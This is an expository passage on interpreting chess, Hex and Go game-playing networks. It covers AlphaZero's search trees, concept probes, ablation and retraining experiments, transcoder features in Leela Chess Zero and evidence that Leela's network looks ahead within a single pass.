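### Is the search itself explicit reasoning?

One objection is that AlphaZero reasons explicitly when it searches, and only its intuition is implicit. While it is choosing a move, its memory contains a tree of moves, replies and further replies, with a visit count and an average value for each. A developer could easily save this tree. People accept "if I take the pawn, she recaptures and my rook is trapped" as a chess player's reason. The tree contains the same kind of information, and the program uses it to choose the move.

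The objection is partly right. By Steiner's test, the tree is an explicit representation of possible continuations, since it is a distinct structure that exists while the program is searching. Unlike a commentator's guess, it is also part of the computation that selects the move. Where a line ends in checkmate, the rules determine the result, so the network's evaluation is not needed. If AlphaZero rejects a move because every line after it ends in a quick checkmate, the complete reason can be read from the tree.

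Most lines in the search tree, usually including the principal variation, stop before the game ends, at a position that the network scores with a single number. That number comes from 20 blocks of convolutions and, unlike a score from Stockfish's old formula, can't be broken down into named terms. The tree therefore shows which later position a move leads to, but not why that position is good, though this can be easier to explain than the move itself.

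Because AlphaZero averages evaluations, the principal variation tells a reader less about its choice than it would with minimax. In the earlier example, B's value of 0.25 is the mean of ten evaluations, and only one of them comes from the position at the end of the principal variation. That position's own value might be 0.4, with the others lowering the average. At 80 thousand positions a second, a one-minute search involves almost five million evaluations, so the principal variation shows very little of what determined the choice.

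The tree also contains no reasons for the moves it leaves out. Suppose that the network gives a move a prior of 0.001 and that the search never tries it. In AlphaGo Zero an untried move has a Q of zero, so after 800 visits its score with c = 1.5 is

0 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √800 / 1 ≈ 0.04

The search ignores a move as long as some other move scores higher. If AlphaZero did not consider a particular sacrifice, the only explanation in the search tree is the low probability the network gave it.

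### Explanations built from search trees

Researchers have tried to make such trees easier to understand, a field that Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) call explainable search. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, they propose using common additions to the search algorithm to provide extra data for explanations, because this requires no knowledge of the particular game.

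In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about recorded search trees. They point out that visit counts and value estimates do not directly explain why a program chose one action and rejected others. They tested the system on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and must avoid holes. The language model received a question such as "Why did the agent choose Up at the current state?" along with statistics from the tree. If the search had barely explored the relevant action, the system ran more simulations from that point before answering.

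Of 21 answers, 15 passed all of the researchers' checks, which tested only whether an answer mentioned the key evidence. In the language model's printed sample answer, the reason given for the agent's move left is that it had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. The same answer contains two different risks for moving down, 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The average value is at least a faithful reason, since the search did use it. It is also fairly easy to interpret in FrozenLake, because a simulation can continue until the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. A chess value of 0.25 from AlphaZero's network is harder to interpret because it has no such simple origin.

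DecodeChess, a commercial service, applies the idea to chess. According to its *Answering Frequently Asked Questions*, it explains an engine's recommended moves in ordinary language, covering threats, plans, concepts and what each piece is doing. McGrath and colleagues report that DecodeChess presents a concept as relevant only if an extensive search tree proves that the concept affects the course of the game, which is a stricter test than a commentator's impression. For example, the tree might show that a threat is real because ignoring it loses a rook.

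However, such an explanation describes the position and may not match how the engine chose its move. DecodeChess uses Stockfish 12 with its neural network, usually searching to a depth of about 24. When two moves lead to quiet positions with no threats, the engine may choose one only because the network scores it higher. An explanation based on the search tree can then only cite that score or give a plausible reason that the engine did not use. DecodeChess's algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it selects its reasons.

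Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* explains an engine's score by estimating how much each piece contributes to it. The method removes pieces from the board in many combinations, has the engine evaluate each resulting position, and calculates a Shapley value for each piece. A player might learn that a score of +0.8 depends mostly on one knight. Stockfish's formula once divided the score by reason, but this method divides it by piece, so the player still has to work out whether the knight matters because it attacks the king, blocks a pawn or defends a bishop.

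McGrath and colleagues thought it would be interesting to apply an approach like DecodeChess's to AlphaZero's search. Their study covered only the network because they wanted to capture the intuitive side of chess play rather than determine the truth about a position.

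## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network doesn't output the named terms that made up a score in Stockfish's old formula, but it might still compute something like them in producing its value. McGrath and colleagues, a team that included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such terms in the network's activations. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, and other researchers have since copied its method or criticised it.

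### How the probes work

A probe learns from examples that give the correct value of a concept in many positions, so the researchers chose concepts that a computer can calculate from the board. They used the terms and total score of Stockfish 8's evaluation formula. They also programmed 116 custom concepts, such as whether a side has both bishops, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, and whether it faces checkmate on the next move.

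For each concept and each block of the network, they trained a separate probe on 100,000 positions. The probe is a weighted sum of the block's activations:

ĉ(s) = w₁h₁(s) + w₂h₂(s) + … + wₙhₙ(s) + b

Here hᵢ(s) is activation i in position s, and ĉ(s) is the probe's estimate of the concept's true value c(s). AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only the probe's weights, and in outline it minimises

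average of (ĉ(s) − c(s))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A block has 16,384 activations, so a probe has enough weights to fit accidental patterns in its training positions. The second part of the formula limits this by penalising every non-zero weight. Most weights end up at zero, which makes the probe a sparse linear probe. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability.

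For concepts with numerical values, the researchers measured success by r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose the true values in four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average, 1.5, would give a sum of 5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. An r² of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average.

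A high probe score can mislead, because some concepts are easy to read from the board itself. Material, for example, can be calculated exactly without a trained network, as a weighted sum of the input planes with 9 for each square holding a queen and so on. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, to see which concepts the network had made easier to read. They also trained probes on random targets, which a probe could appear to predict only by memorising its training positions.

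### What AlphaZero learned, and when

The researchers repeated the probing at many stages of training so they could plot each concept by network depth and training step. AlphaZero had never received a Stockfish score, but after ten blocks of the trained network, a probe (a simple formula applied to the activations) could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75.

Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps, which is early given that the 2017 chess run by Silver and colleagues lasted 700,000. This timing fits Kramnik's study of games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He found that the version from step 32,000 judged the value of the pieces well, unlike the version from step 16,000. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero improved mainly at judging king safety when material was unbalanced, and by step 128,000 it was much better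 at telling which attacks would succeed.

Early in training, AlphaZero tried the possible first moves about equally often, then narrowed its choice. By contrast, players in the earliest recorded human games strongly preferred to open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took up the alternatives over the centuries.

The probes could also detect threats of checkmate. Recognizing such a threat requires considering a move the opponent has not played yet, so the network must work out some consequences of possible moves without help from the search.

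Other concepts were easier to read in the middle of the network than near the end. The network may still use these concepts, because its last blocks produce a policy and a value, and the loss does not reward preserving a concept once it has contributed to those outputs. Some pawn concepts were not readable at any depth. This is only weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores them, because a sparse linear probe can miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

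### Which concepts go with the value

The same study also did the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's value from a weighted sum of human concepts. The size of each weight indicates how closely that concept is associated with the value.

When the researchers used only the numbers of pieces, the weights settled close to the piece values in chess books. With a wider set of concepts, material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. In games between weak players, the side with more pieces usually wins, so material is the easiest useful predictor for the network to find. King safety matters more once the opponent can attack competently. This is a simpler explanation for the order than a likeness between AlphaZero and human beginners, who usually learn chess in a similar order.

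An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish 8's total means that you can largely reconstruct the formula's score from AlphaZero's activations. It doesn't show that you can reconstruct AlphaZero's value from the formula's terms, because the activations could also contain a great deal that isn't in the formula.

McGrath and colleagues found a sign of this in the probe's errors. They examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish 8's total was most wrong. In 12 of them the prediction was much too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

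Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it still includes Black's queen. This does little harm in play because the quiescence search follows captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network has no such step and must produce a sensible value immediately. Its activations apparently represent the queen as already lost.

The probe probably detected part of AlphaZero's own assessment of the position. This assessment agrees with Stockfish's total score in most positions but differs when a queen is about to be captured, so it is not a copy of that score.

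### Represented but not used

A probe can succeed without finding the concept the researchers named. Suppose they look for "White has castled". Players usually castle within about the first fifteen moves, and AlphaZero's input includes the move number, so a probe could score well by predicting "castled" whenever the move number is above twelve. The move number is then a confounder, a different variable that changes along with the concept and produces the probe's success.

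Even if a probe finds the right concept in the network's activations, later layers may not use it. Pálsson notes that probes often do remarkably well on untrained networks. This is especially likely with convolutional networks like AlphaZero's, because they preserve much of the structure of their input. McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose during training, which rules out the simplest form of this problem, but their results are still only correlations.

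Conversely, a concept may be present even when a linear probe can't find it. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it. After training, theirs could compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and restore it almost perfectly.

As the autoencoder trained, the researchers probed for whether White had a queen. Probes of the restored position became steadily more accurate, but the linear probe's accuracy at the 32-number stage levelled off and then fell. Those 32 numbers must still have contained the information about the queen, because the restored position depends entirely on them. A small neural network used as a probe did detect the improvement there. AlphaZero has far more room in each block and less need to pack information so tightly, so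 its linear probes may miss less. Even so, the experiment makes it unsafe to conclude that AlphaZero doesn't represent the missing pawn concepts.

A more powerful probe might calculate the concept itself rather than detect it in the program. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the probe, such as how the program plays, or what happens when it trains without the concept or when someone changes its activations.

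### Hex: testing what the program does

Hex is a convenient game for comparing what a network represents with how it plays. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells on a board. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White the left and right edges. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game cannot end in a draw.

The simplest useful pattern players learn is the bridge. Two pieces of the same colour form a bridge when two empty cells lie between them and each cell touches both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner connects the pieces by filling the other, so the pieces are effectively already connected.

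In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied a strong AlphaZero-style program for Hex on a 9×9 board, at 21 stages of its training. For each Hex pattern they tested, they trained linear probes to tell boards that contained it from boards that did not. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained another set of probes on the results. A rearranged board holds the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. They counted only how much more accurate the probes for the real boards were than those for the rearranged ones.

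They also built behavioural tests, with 100 boards for each pattern. In a bridge test, White fills one of the two empty cells, and Black must fill the other at once to win. The program passes if it wins. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns, such as the bridge, and the probes could detect them.

The program did less well with dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A player should never spend a move on one, and a human expert would consider the concept basic. The finished program plays extremely well, but it still played in dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. The probes were also less accurate for these concepts. The training objective is a likely reason, since a program that is already winning loses nothing by wasting a move.

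About halfway through training, the program with search began to pass more tests, and the network's policy without search improved later. Play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the program discovers concepts through search and the network learns them afterwards.

"Discovers" may be too strong a word for what the search does. A search can pass a bridge test by trying the possible replies and finding that only one wins, without recognising bridges in general. The network cannot try replies, so its activations must contain something that distinguishes these boards from others. On this reading, the search works out the right move separately in thousands of positions, and training turns the results into a general pattern in the weights.

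The network began to rate the correct move well above average before it could choose that move. Learning the layout of the board does not explain this early improvement. The program receives the cells as a plain list and has to learn which of them are neighbours, but the researchers found that it learned this at about the same time as the patterns.

Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers if it was enough to win the game immediately, and in the middle layers if it was useful only in the long run. Lovering and colleagues see a similar tendency in McGrath and colleagues' chess results, where the layers in which "in check" was clearest were higher than those for material imbalance. They suggest that immediate concepts bear directly on the next move, which the final layers have to choose, or that recognising them requires information from more of the board and therefore more layers.

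Go networks show a related division between earlier and later layers. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used written comments on 10,000 Go games, instead of programmed definitions, to identify concepts. Its linear probes predicted from a network's activations whether a commentator would mention a term such as "atari", a threat to capture on the next move. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, later layers represented the commentators' terms better, while earlier layers represented simple patterns of stones better.

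The Hex tests show that the program can do what the concept requires, but not that this ability depends on the activations the probes read. The researchers did not check whether the program misplays a bridge on the boards where its network fails to represent one. All their connecting patterns also call for a similar response, which they describe as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", so a program with only that general idea might pass many of the tests.

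### Training a network without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much a concept matters by withholding it. They retrained the network of Stockfish 15.1 several times, each time leaving out every position that contained a particular concept. For example, one version never saw a position in which only one side had a pair of bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against a version that had trained on everything. The loss in strength served as the measure of importance:

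| Positions left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the dark-squares concept expecting it not to matter, and its small effect is within the margin of error. The other results match chess books, which recommend keeping both bishops but say little in favour of a pair of knights. Retraining also changed the evaluations in sensible ways. Without positions where only one side had a queen, the network's value for a queen fell by about half a pawn.

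Next, they compared these losses with the accuracy of probes on the normal network. For linear probes the correlation was 0.69, the moderate correlation that Pálsson reports in the thesis. The probes detected the pair of bishops and the pair of knights almost equally well, so a researcher relying on probes alone would have ranked the two concepts about equally, although the bishops mattered about twice as much.

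The correlation of 0.69 is very uncertain because it is based on only six concepts. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the experiment establishes little about how closely accuracy and importance agree in general. The experiment also studied Stockfish's small network, which does not learn by self-play. The bishops and knights example is more useful than the correlation, because one clear case is enough to show that equal accuracy need not mean equal importance.

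The researchers also probed the retrained networks for the concepts missing from their training. Accuracy fell noticeably for the queen and the pair of bishops but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. For example, a probe could find a pair of knights almost as easily in a network that had never encountered that advantage in training. Such a network cannot have learned what the advantage is worth, so the probe must have relied on something else, probably general information about which pieces are on the board.

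The size of the fall correlated with importance more strongly than accuracy did, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. However, the test requires retraining the network for every concept, which is practical for Stockfish's network but hardly for AlphaZero, with its 44 million games of self-play.

### Familiar concepts from unfamiliar starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorised openings are of little use, but general advice about central squares or good posts for knights still applies. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used the variant to check whether a network's concepts depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

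Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the general type of network that language models use, to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves in positions from human games played online. The network has 270 million weights. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but plays Chess960 much worse. It learned from another engine's judgements rather than from self-play, which limits what researchers can infer from it about AlphaZero.

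For ordinary chess, the researchers took positions from a collection that experts had labelled with strategic concepts. For Chess960, they had experts label 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They then trained probes on the ordinary positions and tested them on both kinds. The most accurate of their three methods, a sparse linear one, gave these results:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
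|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Across the six concepts and three methods, accuracy drops by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues overstate the fall when their abstract puts it at 10–20%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding, but their figures support a milder claim. Most of what the probes learned from ordinary positions still works in Chess960, since this method remains above 70% for every concept and guessing would be right about half the time.

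The loss could also come from the probes. If knights on outposts usually stand on certain squares in ordinary games, a probe may learn those squares even when the network has a more general concept. Training new probes on Chess960 positions should help settle this. When the researchers did so, accuracy rose for some combinations of concept and method and fell for others. But these probes had only 240 positions to learn from, which could itself have lowered their accuracy.

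The researchers also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 85% in the early layers and between 50% and 65% by layer 15, which they interpret as a drift towards "alien representations". The decline could also come from the methods used. The two more accurate methods read only the part of each layer from which the network will produce its score for the move. Near the end, that part may hold mainly the score, because the network has already used the concept. The third method reads the whole layer and also shows a decline, but it was not very accurate to begin with.

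The comparison also starts at layer 2, without a probe on the raw input, so it is unclear how much of the early accuracy comes from the network and how much was already easy to read from the board.

### Finding and changing features in Leela Chess Zero

All these probes look for concepts that people have already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to human players. Another approach is to let an algorithm divide a network's activations into parts without a list of concepts, and to name the parts afterwards.

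*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero. BT4 keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Attention steps carry information between squares, and between these steps, small networks called MLPs process each square's list separately. Single activations in such a network tend to respond to a confusing mixture of things.

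The researchers trained a simpler stand-in, called a transcoder, for each MLP. If x is the list that goes into the MLP, the transcoder computes

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

The entries of z are called features. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active on any square. Training makes ŷ match the MLP's output as closely as possible. A similar replacement for the attention steps also records which square the information came from. The training data was 800 million squares, or about 12.5 million positions.

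To name a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active and then wrote a rule that a computer could check. One feature is active on the player's own pawns, and its rule fits perfectly. The rules for tactical features fit less well. For example, the rule for a feature labelled as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen held 67% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covers. The researchers suspect that the network divides such threats into finer kinds than their rules describe. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently features responded to the same thing. The transcoders' features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's own MLP units.

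Unlike a probe, this method lets researchers change a feature and observe the effect on the network's moves. They add a multiple of the feature's contribution to the activations:

h(new) = h(old) + α·a·d

Here a is how active the feature is, and d is the pattern it adds to the activations. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution.

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's rook on f7 cannot defend the pawn because a knight on g7 blocks its path. The network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for capturing on d7 with the queen.

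One feature marks the squares that the opponent's rook defends. It is correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activity to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Features related to attacking h7 with the queen became weaker or disappeared. This is much better evidence that the network uses the concept than a probe can provide, because the intervention changed how the network represented one specific fact about the position, and the move became less likely, as a chess player would expect.

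Three other features carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7. When the researchers blocked this route in all three, the probability fell only to 23.4%. Setting α to −2 lowered it to 0.7%, but that subtracts twice what the features contribute instead of just removing it. The drop to 23.4% therefore better indicates how much the network normally depends on these features. Other parts of the network may carry the same information.

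The influential features also differ considerably from one move to another. For each of the network's top two moves in a set of positions, the researchers listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. The average overlap between the two lists corresponds to about 13 shared features, or about three when the network strongly preferred one move. An explanation of one move's probability may therefore omit most of the features that influence the other's.

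The most surprising influence on the mating move was White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with h7. Taking this pawn off the board raised the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there but removing the "own pawn" feature on its square raised it to 90.6%. The feature's name doesn't explain why it affects the move.

Lin and colleagues propose that the network gives too much weight to defence. Removing the pawn feature weakens another feature, which they associate with queen exchanges and with whether White's queen is protected. The network might then treat the queen as exposed and favour moving it. To test this, they suppressed the queen feature directly. The mating move gained 3.6 percentage points, compared with nearly 62 when they removed the pawn feature, so the proposed explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect.

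## Leela Chess Zero: future moves computed inside the network

Lin and colleagues changed how BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network, represented the position on the board. Other researchers have looked for future moves inside an earlier Leela network. If the network looks ahead during a single pass, some of the program's reasoning happens outside the search tree and isn't recorded there.

### A network organised by squares

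*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The project began in 2018, and volunteers' computers play its training games.

The first Leela networks used convolutions, as AlphaZero's did. Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023) reported that a contributor had built an attention-based policy head, and that this opened the way to replacing the whole network with a transformer-like design. Convolutions are slow to connect distant squares, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) argues that such long-range connections matter much more in chess than in Go.

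The change made Leela much stronger. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), without search, BT4's policy was 270 Elo points stronger than that of the best convolutional network, although BT4 was smaller. Monroe and colleagues measured a gain of over 100 points for the full program with search. Transformer versions of Leela have also won three tournaments that included Stockfish, beating it in the final of one.

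A transformer processes a list of items called tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. The network in the look-ahead studies has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and represents each square as a list of 768 numbers.

Attention lets each square collect information from every square on the board, in shares that the network computes afresh for each position. Each layer does this 24 times in parallel, through separate units called heads. In outline, a head adds the following to square i:

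a(i,1)·v(1) + a(i,2)·v(2) + … + a(i,64)·v(64)

Here v(j) is the information from square j, and a(i,j) is the share of it that square i receives. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 shares, so the 360 heads together have about 1.5 million.

The shares depend partly on what is on the two squares and partly on a term that the network computes from the whole board. Monroe and colleagues show how these combine for a white rook on c1. One part gives larger shares to squares with important pieces, and the other to squares a rook's move away. Together they direct the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5.

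The policy head computes a move's probability from the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Information about the next move must therefore reach those squares by the end of the network. This suggested to researchers that the network might also store later moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Puzzles that are hard to solve by heuristics

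In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found the first direct evidence that a chess network uses its own future moves without tree search. They studied Leela's network alone. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing only its policy's moves, had reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. In these studies, each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the solver's second.

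The researchers discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, because such a puzzle might need only a simple heuristic. They required the large network to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the right line. They also required the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

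In one position, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A network might give the knight move a high probability because it represents the rook move and its consequences. It might also have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when the pieces stand roughly like this. Either process could produce the same probability, so the policy alone doesn't show which one the network used.

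### Replacing the activations on one square

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching, a way to test which activations affect an output. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board. They then ran it on the puzzle again, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the right move became much less likely, the original activations must have held information that the network needed.

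If the altered board has an extra black pawn guarding g6, the knight move fails for an obvious reason, and the experiment reveals little about look-ahead. The researchers therefore generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that cut the large network's probability for the solution to less than 10% but barely affected the tiny network's. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, on the same file as h4.

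At an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect because it is the only square where the two boards differ. At a middle layer, the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later. Near the end of the network, it comes from patching g6, the square from which the policy head reads the knight move.

The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect by the fall in the log odds of the right move, where a move with probability p has log odds

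ln( p / (1 − p) )

At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

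The activations on h4 clearly matter, but they don't necessarily represent a future move. In many puzzles the piece may already attack its destination square, and the activations might represent only that. Stronger evidence would connect h4 to the choice of the first move.

### Following information from h4 to g6

The researchers next patched the output of each attention head separately. Head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, these squares are h4 and g6, and the share a(g6,h4) sets how much g6 takes from h4.

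The researchers tested the connection by ablation, which means removing part of a network and observing what changes. They set only this one share to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 shares all at once had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", because the rook move comes later in the game but influences the choice of the knight move. Consistent with this, the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters most after layer 12. In most puzzles, however, removing the share had a smaller effect, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

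Information about a future move is useful only if the network also works out what the move would achieve. The researchers found 78 attention heads whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of a piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head connects squares along ranks and files, so it could help compute what a rook would attack from h4 before any rook is there.

They tested this by blocking information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that will move there. In the knight puzzle, that would mean cutting the rook heads' connections out of h4, except the one to d4, where the rook starts. The knight puzzle was not part of the result, because they measured the effect only in puzzles that continue after the third move. In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in the heads for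 other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square, had little effect.

The information leaving the square matters mainly in the attention heads that match the piece due to arrive there, as one would expect if the network were computing the consequences of the move. This is better evidence of look-ahead than the patching result alone.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The researchers also trained probes to identify the third move. They modelled the probe on head 12, which compares pairs of squares. For the knight puzzle, the probe gives every square y the score

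score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(g6))

where h(y) is the list of activations on square y. U and V are tables of learned numbers that reduce each list from 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the predicted landing square, which should be h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece starts, which should be d4.

The probe was most accurate after layer 12, at 92% on puzzles it had not trained on. The abstract presents this as the accuracy for the best move two turns ahead, but in the detailed results it is the accuracy for that move's landing square. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

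### Longer lines and rival first moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies these methods to longer puzzles and finds some information in the network about moves as late as the seventh, which is the solver's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results for the fifth move are more convincing, but they depend on the kind of puzzle.

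Cruz classified puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the capturing pawn land on one square and the rook on another. The importance of the fifth move's square differed considerably between these patterns:

| Pattern | Moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent replies on the square where the solver has just landed | Strong |
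| 11234 | Each move lands on a new square | Moderate |
| 11233 | The solver lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The important heads also varied from puzzle to puzzle. Head 12 of layer 12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, especially those that ended in checkmate, like the knight puzzle. Head 17 of the same layer was more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out.

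Head 12 often responded to the same pattern whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network reuses one procedure at several distances. But Cruz reports puzzle types that did not fit this rule.

Patching the squares of the opponent's later moves had little effect, but probes could still find these moves. The network may use this information indirectly. The opponent's best reply is also close to forced in most of these puzzles, so replacing the information about it may not make the first move look much worse.

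Cruz also asked whether the network follows more than one line of play. Only about 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles were suitable, mainly because the network had to give two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers alternatives.

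This result suggests that the network computes a continuation for each candidate move. But the move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one automatically raises the others. The result would therefore look much the same if each continuation supported only its own first move and the network never compared the positions the two lines lead to. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz reports.

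### How much the evidence supports

The filtering left only 2.5% of the original puzzles, mostly because the tiny network could solve many of the rest. The remaining puzzles were a sensible place to search for look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not adjust the filters to improve their results. But the puzzles do not measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, and the researchers do not claim that it does so in every position.

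The filtering also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. In the other 17%, most of the effects were much weaker, and the result for head 12 reversed, as removing the single share from the third move's square to the first move's square had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 shares. The head may therefore specialise in sacrifices, or at least do something different in other positions.

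Many ordinary positions have several reasonable continuations, so there is no single correct third move. The probe could not be scored fairly on these positions, even if the network were looking ahead.

The random network is a necessary control because probes can succeed even on untrained networks. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The probe on the random network reached 15%, probably because the puzzles have regularities that a probe can learn from the positions of the pieces. The rise to 92% therefore comes from what the network learned in training. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the test on 23,601 solved puzzles and reached 90%. They used the same network, so their result confirms the measurement but doesn't show that other networks look ahead.

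A control with random weights can't rule out every simpler explanation. A trained network might mark all the squares where its pieces have strong moves, and a probe could pick h4 from these even if the network did not represent the rook move as following the knight move. The ablations make this explanation less likely because they show that information from the later square affects the choice of the earlier move.

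Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network may have learned a pattern that already includes a knight sacrifice, a pawn capture and a rook move. Recognising the pattern would activate information about the rook move without step-by-step calculation. This would still be look-ahead in the broad sense of using information about future moves, but it might fail when familiar elements combine in an unfamiliar way.

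Some of Cruz's examples suggest that the network's lookahead can fail. Cruz found no 112 puzzle in the Lichess collection where the network's two preferred first moves both forced checkmate on the third move, so Cruz composed some. Even in relatively simple ones, the network sometimes chose neither winning move. A tree search covering three moves would have found both.

Looking ahead along one line is also more limited than general search, which compares many lines and can continue for longer in a difficult position. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle and did not identify the algorithm that produces it. The network always stops after 15 layers, however hard the position is. As with AlphaZero, training may encourage the network to compute some of what the search would otherwise compute. The developers trained this network on games that an earlier network generated, but the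 training target was much the same as in self-play.

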